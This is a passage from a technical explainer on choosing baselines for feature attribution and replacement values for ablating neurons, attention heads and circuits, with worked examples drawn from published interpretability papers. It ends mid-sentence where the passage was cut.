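Zero is the usual baseline. Its main weakness is that a feature whose value is already zero gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. Any baseline has the same problem with features that equal it. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline, which is zero for such a feature, and in Baseline Shapley, replacing a value with itself never changes the output.

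Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no credit for the model's prediction of danger. They found the same effect in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit for the prediction "killer whale". When they chose another colour as the baseline, pixels of that colour received no credit instead.

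A feature at its baseline value is meant to count as absent, but that value can itself be informative, depending on what the numbers describe. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains networks that predict physical processes, such as the spread of heat or the flow of air past a cylinder, and describes the baseline as "zero if applicable". In a heat problem, zero can mean that a region starts with no heat, which is a reasonable way to represent absence. In a stream of air, zero velocity means that the air in that region stands still, so the baseline in effect adds an obstacle.

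### What the alternatives assume

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several replacements for the black image. To see how they differ, suppose a network's score for "killer whale" includes the term 10(1 − x), where x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The pixel is part of the whale and has a brightness of 0.1. For a term like this, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give the pixel an attribution of 10(b − 0.1), where b is its baseline value.

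| Baseline | Value put in place of the pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −1 |
| Blur, deep inside the whale | 0.1 | 0 |
| Blur, near the whale's edge | 0.4 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 0.5 on average | 4 on average |
| Mean of the training images | 0.6 | 5 |
| Maximum distance | 1 | 9 |

The maximum-distance baseline gives every pixel the valid value farthest from its own, so every pixel differs from the original. For a photograph of a whale, the result is roughly a negative, in which the whale is still easy to recognise. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore doubt that this baseline represents missing information.

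Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A blurred photograph looks to most people as if it is missing information, but pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change. Broad shapes and colours therefore remain in the baseline, and the attribution method credits edges and fine texture.

Uniform noise draws each pixel at random from the valid range. Gaussian noise starts from the original image and adds a random amount to each pixel. Both treat pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours. A random image can also match the input in places by chance, so Sturmfels and colleagues average the scores over many draws. With Gaussian noise, the average value at each pixel is the pixel's own value, apart from clipping at black and white, so the scores on a linear term like the one above nearly cancel out.

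The mean image keeps the typical brightness at each position, but it is a blurry grey image that resembles none of the images it came from. Expected Gradients avoids this by drawing baselines from the training data and averaging the Integrated Gradients scores over them. Each baseline is then realistic, although the mixtures of baseline and input still are not. The method needs more computation than using a single baseline, and it assumes that a random case is the right comparison.

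Sturmfels and colleagues did not find a best baseline, and they warn against choosing the one that produces the most convincing pictures. They demonstrated the danger with images of handwritten digits, altering the top left corner so that its brightness indicated the correct answer. A network reached over 99% accuracy on these images and relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced sensible-looking pictures that traced the digits. Expected Gradients correctly highlighted the corner.

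### A baseline at the decision threshold

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) call a value α neutral if a decision depends on whether the network's prediction is above or below it. If a bank refuses a loan whenever the predicted probability of default exceeds 0.5, then α is 0.5. The baseline should be an input for which the network outputs α, so that the scores explain how far an applicant's prediction is from the threshold.

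Usually many inputs qualify as neutral. Suppose a model computes debt − income − 10, in thousands of dollars, and a positive result means a probability of default above 0.5. Debts are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and incomes between 0 and 80. An applicant with a debt of 35 and an income of 15 gets a result of 10, so the bank refuses the loan.

| Baseline (debt, income) | Result at baseline | Score of debt | Score of income | Sum |
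|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 40), the average person | −30 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| (10, 0), on the threshold | 0 | 25 | −15 | 10 |
| (30, 20), on the threshold | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both baselines on the threshold leave the same gap of 10 to explain. But one of them sets income to zero, so the applicant's income of 15 counts in their favour.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by making every feature equally extreme. They pick a proportion p, then set each feature that raises the output to the value that exceeds a share p of the data, and each feature that lowers the output to the value that exceeds a share 1 − p. As p increases from 0 to 1, the output rises from its lowest value to its highest, passing α at some point. In the loan example this happens at p = 0.75, which gives the baseline (30, 20), with a debt higher than 75% of debts and an income higher than only 25% of incomes.

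Izzo and colleagues prove that such a baseline exists if the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum is continuous and monotonic, and if every input feature has a continuous distribution without gaps, which rules out yes-or-no features. The proof covers only single-layer networks, where each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. For deeper networks, they treat each neuron as a small single-layer network and search backwards from the output. This produces many baselines, which they use together in an expanded copy of the network. An absent feature can therefore take different values in different parts of the copy, which no single input to the original network can reproduce. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

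The tests used 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features and a nonlinear boundary between two classes, and a small balanced sample from a dataset of 29,351 credit card clients with 23 features each. As more features were replaced, only the neutral baseline brought the network's confidence steadily down to zero on both. The full baseline gives a prediction of 0.5 by construction, so confidence had to end at zero, and the steadiness of the decline is the more informative result. The neutral baseline and a sample of real inputs did about equally well at ranking features by importance.

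### Many inputs with the same neutral prediction

A threshold is useful for explaining a decision, but explaining why a prediction is unusual requires comparing it with a typical one. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, defines the neutral prediction as the one a model would make without any information about the case. This is the mean for a numerical outcome and the frequency of each class for a classification.

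The two definitions can lead to opposite explanations. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and a model gives one payment a 30% chance of fraud. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), this prediction is 3.75 above the neutral value if that value is 1%, but 0.85 below it if it is a 50% threshold for blocking payments. The scores explain why the payment looks suspicious when measured from 1%, and why it was not blocked when measured from 50%.

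Averaging the inputs does not necessarily produce a neutral prediction. Hentschel's example is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The mean prediction is 2, but the mean input (0, 0) gives 1, because (x₁ − 1)² is 1 at the mean and averages 2 over the data. The inputs that do give 2 form a curve. For the input (2, 3), where the output is 4, points on that curve lead to very different scores:

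| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean input | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (3, −2) | 2 | −3 | 5 | 2 |

Requiring a neutral prediction fixes the total to be explained but not how it is divided among the features. Hentschel therefore averages over real inputs whose predictions are close to neutral, giving the closest ones the most weight, and adjusts the weights until the average prediction is exactly neutral. A point such as (3, −2) then has little influence because few real inputs lie near it.

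In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) applies the idea to SHAP and criticises the baseline of Izzo and colleagues as a single artificial point that may lie far from any data. Izzo and colleagues' search also adjusts only one number, p, but a baseline must meet nine conditions at once for a ten-class network to be neutral about every class. For a network that classified small images of digits, a black image was 2.13 units away from the neutral prediction and the mean image was 0.83 away. A random sample of 100 images was 0.27 away on average, and 100 images chosen for neutrality were 0.16 away.

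A random sample comes fairly close, but it mixes cases with high and low predictions, while Hentschel's sample contains only cases with unremarkable predictions. In the example with the curve, a full random sample gives both features an average score of 0 across a million inputs. The neutral sample gives x₁ an average of 0.44 and x₂ an average of −0.44, because inputs near the curve tend to have a high x₂. Hentschel counts this difference as a bias of the random sample, but it is a bias only if the question is about cases with unremarkable predictions.

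Hentschel also stresses that a fixed rule selects the same inputs every time, so the scores do not vary between runs. They can still be inaccurate. With 101 selected inputs, the averages were 0.62 and −0.56. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on this function, so most of the discrepancy must come from the small sample. Hentschel acknowledges that a neutral sample does not make the coalitions realistic, because they still combine features from different cases.

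### The least decided prediction

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that an input can be uninformative to people, relative to the data, or to the model. A black image looks empty to a person, but for a network that separates black images from white ones it settles the matter. Tan measures what the model gets from an input by the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

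$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 50%, and 0.06 for 99% and 1%. Tan's baseline is the input whose prediction has the highest entropy. One search finds it by changing an input in small steps that raise the entropy, and the same baseline is then used for every prediction of that model.

Tan tested the idea on small datasets built so that only certain features determined the label. Among baselines with the same value for every feature, those that gave the most accurate explanations were close to the peak in entropy. The main results come from explaining an all-zero input. A zero baseline was bound to do badly there because it matches the input and so cannot credit any feature. Tan reports that other inputs gave consistent results.

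On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a baseline of zero worked well for two networks whose entropy peaked near zero. For two others, entropy peaked elsewhere, and the best baseline shifted in the same direction. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows the true explanation for a digit, so Tan had to substitute a combination of several explanation methods.

Equal probabilities are also a doubtful starting point when some classes are rare. In the fraud example, entropy is highest at 50%, but a model with no information about a payment should predict a 1% chance of fraud.

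*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies the neutral prediction but not the baseline input. The method starts from the image and changes it step by step so that the network's predictions move towards equal probabilities. This movement is meant to follow the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao distance, which represents probabilities by their square roots, as points on a sphere. Halfway from certainty to a tie between two classes, the probabilities on this route are 85% and 15%, whereas a straight line would give 75% and 25%. The method adds up the gradients along the resulting series of images.

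The final image is the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the original image and its output for the final one. If the process stops before the prediction reaches equal probabilities, the scores still add up correctly, but they are measured against a prediction that is not neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore measure the error in the sum separately from the prediction's distance from equal probabilities. They also smooth the changes to the image, because changes too small for people to see can alter a network's prediction.

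Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, argue that black, blurred and noisy baselines each bring in an assumption about colour, texture or fine detail that may not hold for the network. A network trained partly on blurred pictures, for example, may be just as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original image. Their method, UNI, copies the network and adjusts the copy's weights by one step that makes it worse at classifying the image. It then searches for a baseline, which is a slightly altered image to which the original network responds as the copy responds to the unaltered one. On all six networks they tested, confidence rose more consistently along the path to the image from this baseline than from a black one.

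UNI keeps the baseline within a fixed distance of the image, so the network may lose only part of its confidence, and the scores account only for that loss. A pixel that the search doesn't change still matches the baseline and scores zero, but the network's behaviour determines which pixels those are.

### Learned baselines

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look for the baseline that gives the simplest account of how features combine. They divide the output into effects of groups of features. The effect of a group S is

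$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The joint effect of two features is the value of both together, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of neither. For the company with two employees, this is 50 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 20, the extra profit from working together. The Shapley value divides each group's joint effect equally among its members.

In one example, the output is (p − 2)(q − 3), and we want to explain why it equals 1 when p = 3 and q = 4.

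| | Baseline (2, 3) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 2 |
| Output with p only | 0 | −2 |
| Output with q only | 0 | −1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of p alone | 0 | −4 |
| Effect of q alone | 0 | −3 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley value of p | ½ | −1 |
| Shapley value of q | ½ | 0 |

Ren and colleagues call (2, 3) the correct baseline values because, with them, a single joint effect accounts for the whole output. A wrong baseline tends to split the effect of a large group of inputs into many effects of smaller groups. Their method therefore adjusts the baseline values to keep the effects of small groups low. On 100 generated functions whose correct baseline values were known, it recovered about 98% of those values.

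"Correct" here depends on accepting that the simplest account is the right one. The scores for (1, 1) are still accurate, but they explain why the output is 1 instead of the 2 it would have been at the baseline.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well common baselines remove information from images. They replaced random patches of an image, added up the sizes of all the group effects that remained or newly appeared, and subtracted the amount that pure noise produces. They divided the result by the total for the original image. A ratio near 0 means the replacement removed most effects and created few. They used 20 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

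| Patches replaced with | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values inferred from the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, filling patches with zeros left a larger total than the original image had. The learned values did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as expected of values trained to suppress such effects. Among the simple baselines of zero, mean and blur, the mean did best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10, so none of the three is a safe default for all images.

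In another example from Ren and colleagues, a network uses census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of zero received a large positive score with the baseline values of SAGE, an earlier method based on Shapley values, as if having no capital gain were a sign of a high income. Ren and colleagues call this result abnormal, and it deserves a check. But they judged it by what a capital gain ought to mean, and the network may have learned something else, as the one that read the corner of the digits had. A zero baseline would have given the capital gain a more sensible-looking score of exactly zero, but it would have done so whatever the network had learned.

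### Whether the output should play a part

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the input alone should determine the baseline, and they reject the search for a neutral output. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a picture and gives each one a class score and box coordinates. A neutral class score might be 0, and neutral box coordinates might be the origin, but finding an input that produces both is close to impossible. A black image does not, because DETR still draws boxes on it and scores them. Cui and Fan conclude that one should choose an input, accept whatever the network outputs for it, and read the attributions as explaining the difference between that output and the output for the input being studied.

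This is a good argument against expecting one input to be neutral for every output of a network. It is weaker against Hentschel's approach, which uses many inputs and would treat the average box as neutral rather than the arbitrarily chosen origin.

Cui and Fan allow any image as a baseline but recommend an image of zeros, arguing that people and models both read pixel values from zero. Many networks, however, receive rescaled pixel values that don't start at zero. In Tan's experiments on MNIST, the values ran from −0.42 to 2.82, so zero was a dark grey. Izzo and colleagues note that after standardisation, a common rescaling that gives every feature a mean of zero, a baseline of zeros is the mean input.

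They are right that attributions always explain a difference from the baseline's output, even if no one checked that output first. Ignoring the baseline's output is harmless when the question names the input to compare against. If someone wants to know why DETR found a cyclist in one photograph of a street and not in another, the other photograph is the baseline, whatever DETR outputs for it. But when the question is about an output, ignoring the baseline's output can lead to an answer to a different question. In the loan example, using the average person as the baseline leaves a gap of 40 to explain, although the applicant is only 10 away from approval.

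### Matching the baseline to the question

A practical rule is to finish the sentence "Why this output rather than …?" and let the ending determine the baseline.

| Why this output rather than … | Baseline | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| the output for that other case? | the other case | the difference between the two outputs |
| the output for a blank image? | an image that is blank in this setting | the difference from the output for the blank image |
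| the output for a random case? | a random sample of real inputs | the difference from the sample's average output |
| an unremarkable prediction? | real inputs with predictions near the average | the difference from the average prediction |
| a different decision? | inputs at the decision threshold | the distance from the threshold |

A baseline can also represent a group. Hentschel suggests explaining a rejected credit application by comparing it with accepted ones. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) look for baselines with a medical meaning. For the patient with a blood sugar of 0, the obvious question is why the model predicts more risk than for a healthy person, so a normal blood sugar level is a better baseline than zero.

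Two quick checks can show whether a baseline fits its question. The first is to run the network on the baseline and see whether the output matches the ending of the sentence. If the baseline is a sample, this check should cover the spread of the outputs as well as their average. The second is to list the features that have the same value in the input and the baseline. These features will all score zero, so a question about any of them needs a different baseline.

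## Choosing a replacement value for neurons, attention heads and layers

People can judge by looking whether a black image seems empty, but they can't do the same for the 64 numbers output by an attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Researchers therefore choose replacement values by rule. Six rules are common, and they can give very different answers. In one well-studied case, the harshest rule typically makes a part of the network look nine times as important as the mildest does.

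### Six kinds of ablation

Let h(x) be a feature's activation on input x, and let f(x, a) be the network's output on x when a researcher sets that feature to a. The ordinary output is then f(x, h(x)). Let D be the collection of inputs under study, and let x′ be another input drawn at random from D.

| Ablation | Value put in place of h(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if this feature added nothing to later computation? |
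| Mean | E[h(x′)], the average activation over D | What if it had its average value on every input? |
| Noise | h(x) + ε, where ε is random with mean 0 | How much does the output depend on its precise value? |
| Resample | h(x′), repeated for many x′ | What if its value came from some other input? |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of x with one chosen aspect changed | How much of that aspect's influence passes through this feature? |
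| Optimal | a*, the constant that does the least damage | How well could the network do with no information from this feature? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. Its constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Bigl[L\bigl(f(x, a),\, f(x, h(x))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The loss L measures how far the altered output is from the network's original output. For language models, Li and Janson use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean activation and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss.

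A small example shows how the six differ. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on half the inputs and 5 on the other half, and the network outputs the square of the activation, which is 1 or 25. The loss is the squared difference from the original output.

| Ablation | Value put in | Output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, pairing each input with one of the other kind | 5 for 1, and 1 for 5 | 25 for 1, and 1 for 25 | 576 |
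| Zero | 0 | 0 | 313 |
| Resample | 1 or 5 at random | 1 or 25 | 288 |
| Mean | 3 | 9 | 160 |
| Optimal | 3.61 | 13 | 144 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | near the original | usually near the original | 55 |

Mean and resample ablation sound alike, but they average at different stages. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once with the result. Resample ablation runs the network with many different activations and averages the effects:

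$$\text{mean: } f\bigl(x,\, \mathbb{E}[h(x')]\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{resample: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x,\, h(x'))\bigr]$$

In the example, mean ablation gives an output of 9, while resampling gives an average output of 13. The two agree whenever the rest of the network is linear in the feature. Resampling applies the random-baseline value function to internal features, averaging outputs over many baselines, whereas zero, mean and optimal ablation each use a single baseline.

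With resampling, the result also depends on whether the researcher averages the outputs or the losses. Comparing the average output of 13 with the original outputs gives a loss of 144. Li and Janson instead compute the loss on every run and average the losses, which gives 288 because each run produces either the right output or a badly wrong one.

Causal theory does not determine which replacement value to use. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) allows an intervention to fix a variable at any constant.

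In a language model, a feature has a separate activation at each position in the text, so Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, but they pool the later positions, which only the longer prompts reach. Without pooling, the "mean" at the final position of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own activation, which would reveal which prompt it was. They leave the first position unchanged even under zero ablation. It holds a padding token that is the same in every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when nothing else in the text stands out.

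### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson argue that replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later parts of the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with other features and put later layers into a state they weren't trained to handle.

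Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, where one feature alone determines the label. If that feature stopped carrying information, a sensible network would give each label 50% probability, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the feature's activation from the other input, the network gives the wrong label 100% probability, and the loss is infinite. The network loses the same information in both cases, so the extra loss in the second case comes from the activation the researcher inserted.

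This distinction is more precise than the usual complaint that ablation puts a network off-distribution. Li and Janson point out that one can usually work out a neuron's activation from the others in its layer. Almost any change to one neuron therefore creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Many such changes are harmless because the new value has the same effect on later layers as the old one. The swap in the two-label example does enormous damage even though the inserted activation is ordinary.

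To measure a feature's importance, Li and Janson want to count deletion and leave out spoofing. They do this by looking for the replacement that does the least damage among all those that carry no information about the input. The best choice is always a constant, and the proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the feature is set to a on every input. Now take any replacement A, possibly random, that is independent of the input. Because A tells us nothing about which input the network is processing, the average loss for those runs in which A happens to equal a is simply g(a). The overall loss is an average of such terms, and an average cannot be below its smallest possible term:

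$$\mathbb{E}_A\bigl[g(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

In the squaring example, g(1) and g(5) are both 288, so resampling between them gives a loss of 288. The constant a* ≈ 3.61 gives a loss of 144, the lowest possible for any input-independent replacement. Since a* also removes all the information, Li and Janson attribute any loss above g(a*) to spoofing. Zero ablation's loss of 313 would then consist of 144 from deletion and 169 from spoofing. They add that some spoofing may remain even at a*, if every value the feature could take gives the network some information.

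The proof does not cover noise or counterfactual ablation, because their replacement values depend on the input. Noise does less damage than a* in the example because it leaves most of the information in place.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured this gap in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately), one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the sentence with other names chosen at random.

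| Ablation | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.59 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

The proof guarantees that the shares for zero, resample and mean ablation cannot exceed 100%, and the experiment measures how large they are. If Li and Janson are right about what the excess means, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself. The ablations also differ in which components they rank as most important, and zero ablation's ranking is the furthest from counterfactual ablation's, so rescaling alone would not fix the problem.

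Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. A few components must account for most of that difference. Heads that carry names are plausible candidates, because swapping their activations gives the model a wrong name, whereas replacing them with a constant can leave its prediction uncertain. These 2024 results cover one small model and one artificial task, so the percentages may not hold for other networks.

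That comparison left out noise, which Li and Janson tested separately on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Researchers use noise in causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model retrieves a fact. For example, they add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which makes the model less likely to answer "Paris". Then they restore the original activations of a few layers at a time to see which layers make "Paris" more likely again.

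On a large set of such prompts, the average probability of the correct answer was 30.6%. Noise reduced it to 12.3%, and a fitted constant in place of the subject reduced it to 8.7%, so the noise had left some information behind. The constant also separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Li and Janson fitted the constant to make the restored answers as accurate as possible, which partly explains the higher peak, but not why groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

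### Whether a fitted constant is neutral

A constant can do little damage without being neutral. The two properties are closest when one feature alone determines the output. In the squaring example, the fitted constant produces an output of 13, which is the average output over the data and therefore a neutral prediction in Hentschel's sense. Similarly, under KL divergence, the single prediction with the lowest average loss is the average of the network's predictions. Li and Janson also show that the best constant is the mean activation if the rest of the network is linear in the feature, the loss is squared error, and an independence condition holds. Mean ablation is then a special case of optimal ablation.

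The constant carries information about the task, though not about the particular input. Suppose that 90% of inputs in the two-label classifier have the first label. The best constant now makes the network predict 90% and 10%, and the average loss is 0.33 instead of 0.69. The feature works as before, but its measured importance has roughly halved because the label is easier to guess without it. The lower value is reasonable as a measure of how much information the feature supplies on these inputs, but it would be misleading as a general description of the feature.

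A more serious worry is that the search may find a value that makes the network work in a new way. Suppose a feature always lies between 0 and 1 in ordinary use, but setting it to 7 activates a second route through the network that computes the same answer without the feature. The search would return 7 with no loss in performance, and the feature would look useless although the network relies on it for every input. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate unused mechanisms, but they think it unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

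Some training methods, however, encourage spare mechanisms. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training so that the network learns to function without them. Li and Janson note that this leads many components to share the same work. Dropout also trains the network to process a zero as a missing component, which makes zero ablation a fair test of deletion. But retraining a network with dropout to make zero neutral would produce a different network from the one under study.

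This concern is greater when researchers ablate many features together. They do this to test a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they think performs a task, by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections for good circuits of 1,000 connections for the task with names. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with fitted constants, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

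They read this as a sign that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than other ablations had suggested. They also note that circuits researchers found by hand are close to the best possible for their size under optimal ablation, but look poor under the alternatives. That is real support, since those researchers did not use fitted constants. But ablating everything outside a circuit requires fitting thousands of numbers to the task, and some of the improvement may come from those numbers rather than the circuit.

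For attribution, the loss is also limited because it has no sign, so it cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular output. The best constant for a feature also depends on what else the researcher ablates, whereas Baseline Shapley needs one set of values for every coalition. The researcher could fit the constants once and reuse them, but they would no longer be optimal for most coalitions.

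It is safest to treat an optimal-ablation loss as a lower limit on the damage from losing a feature's information. If the loss is large, the feature matters for the task, because every replacement that ignores the input will do at least as much damage. A small loss is harder to interpret, since the feature may be unimportant or the constant that replaced it may have compensated for its absence.

### The case for resampling

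Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefer resampling activations to replacing them with constants, as zero and mean ablation do. They developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

One objection to zero and the mean is that they may be unlike any activation the network produces. For example, if a pair of neurons represents the time of day as a point on a clock face, every real activation lies on the rim, but their average lies at the centre. Nothing in training determined how later layers respond to the centre, even though it might seem a good way to represent "no particular time". The objection applies to fitted constants too. In the squaring example, the fitted constant is 3.61, but the activation is always 1 or 5.

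Replacing a module's output with a constant can also change measured performance in arbitrary ways. Suppose a module plays no part in predicting prices for some group of houses, but setting it to its mean raises every prediction. If the model's predictions for those houses are usually too high, the ablation makes them less accurate, and the module seems useful. If they are usually too low, the ablation makes them more accurate, and the module seems harmful. Measuring the loss against the network's own predictions, as Li and Janson do, removes the apparent improvement because any change then counts as damage, but the module would still look important when it is not.

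The remaining objection is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation the network may depend on. For example, a model might normally use modules M1 and M2 but have learned through dropout to use M3 whenever M2 is zero. Setting M2 to zero makes M3 take over, so the output barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling, which inserts M2's activation from another input, does not trigger M3, so performance falls. This drop indicates that the model uses M2 when M2 is working, even though zero ablation indicates that it can manage without M2.

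One objection to resampling is that it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one of Li and Janson's prompts, Alice and Bob find a bone and Alice gives it to someone, so the model should answer "Bob". If a researcher replaces a head's activation with one from a sentence about Charlie and David, the model may stop predicting "Bob" either because it lost the information pointing to Bob or because it gained information pointing to David. Repeating the test with other sentences varies the wrong answer, but each run still pushes the model towards one. This is why resampling raises the loss twice as much as the best constant does in the squaring example.

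Resampling can also disrupt a sentence in ways unrelated to the task. Li and Janson compared the names task, whose prompts have several sentence structures, to a task whose prompts all follow the pattern "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18". Resampling did much more damage on the names task. They attribute this to mismatched positions, which can put an activation from the middle of one phrase into the middle of another.

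I think resampling is better suited to testing a claim that a feature does not matter than to measuring how much it does. If swapping in values from other inputs leaves every output nearly unchanged, the feature's variation has little effect on the task. Li and Janson's proof implies that replacing the feature with the best constant would then do little damage too. But if resampling does a lot of damage, the researcher still has to find out how much of it came from inserting values that point to wrong answers.

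### Changing one thing at a time

Counterfactual ablation reduces the disruption by keeping most of the input the same. In the sentence about a conflict, the first year is 1889, so the model should complete the second year with digits greater than 89. Researchers create the matched input by changing 1889 to 1801, which makes nearly every two-digit completion valid. The sentence structure and subject stay the same, so the swapped activations differ from the originals mainly in what they indicate about the first year.

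Swapping in an activation from a matched input works only when the two inputs line up word for word. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so the swap would put the activation for "a" where the one for "city" belongs. For broad abilities such as grammar, it is hard to say what the matched input should be. A fitted constant needs no matched input and can be the same at every position, which Li and Janson regard as a major advantage for studying ordinary text.

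The matched input also determines what the experiment measures. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), discusses replacing one of the names in the sentence about the store with a random name. The experiment then measures how the model chooses the correct name over a random one. It would not reveal the parts that lead the model to produce a name at all, because those parts behave the same way on both sentences.

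### One circuit, many scores

The researchers who first described GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task reported that it accounts for 87% of the model's performance. This figure measures faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name in the sentence. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that contain three unrelated names.

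In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the score, but the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components, not individual connections. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Ablating at every position in the text, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered it. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating individual connections at specified positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

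Less conspicuous choices also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. It also rose when Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for each sentence instead of calculating one percentage from the averaged logit differences. Scores varied widely between sentences even when everything else was fixed, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual inputs.

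Which connections belong to a circuit can depend on the replacement value, so these are not errors in measuring a single true circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so its workings are fully known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it tells the head where each character is. This position information is the same in every text, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy and the output does not change. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

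Both answers are correct, and confusing them has distorted comparisons between methods. An earlier study used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth for testing three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling. All three seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues tested the algorithms against the resample-ablation circuit instead, and adapted two of them to work with connections rather than components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

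They recommend choosing the ablation based on what counts as part of the task. They suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the parts that make the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation for one limited to the parts that choose the right name. Mean ablation suits the second case because the average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common.

### Newer evidence

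The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tries to make such comparisons fair by fixing the test. It covers four tasks, supplies a matched input for every prompt, and always uses counterfactual ablation to evaluate circuits. Its faithfulness formula also makes the role of the baseline explicit:

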